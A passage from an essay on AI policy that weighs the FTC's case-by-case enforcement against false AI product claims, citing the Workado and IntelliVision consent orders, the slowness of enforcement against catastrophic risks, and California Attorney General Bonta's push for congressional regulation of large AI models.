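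People who favour case-by-case enforcement argue that it lets companies experiment and punishes only those that mislead or harm someone. The Commission doesn't have to predict which AI products will be dangerous or write a technical standard that will soon be obsolete. Honest companies benefit too, because a detector truthfully advertised as 80 per cent accurate will struggle to sell against one falsely advertised as 98 per cent accurate.

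This works reasonably well for a product like Workado's, where the customer loses a subscription fee or wrongly accuses a student and the company can correct its advertising. It works much less well for catastrophic risks, because a later order could not undo the damage. It is also slow. The Commission challenged website claims about Workado's training data that dated from October 2023, and the final order came 22 months after that date. OpenAI went from its first model treated as High in cyber capability to its first at the Critical level in about a third of that time.

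A consent order binds only the company that signs it, and because Workado and IntelliVision settled, no court decided how much evidence an AI claim needs. As with SB 53, enforcement may also discourage companies from making precise promises. Bonta doesn't appear to think lawsuits are enough. In September, two months before he sued OpenAI, he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).
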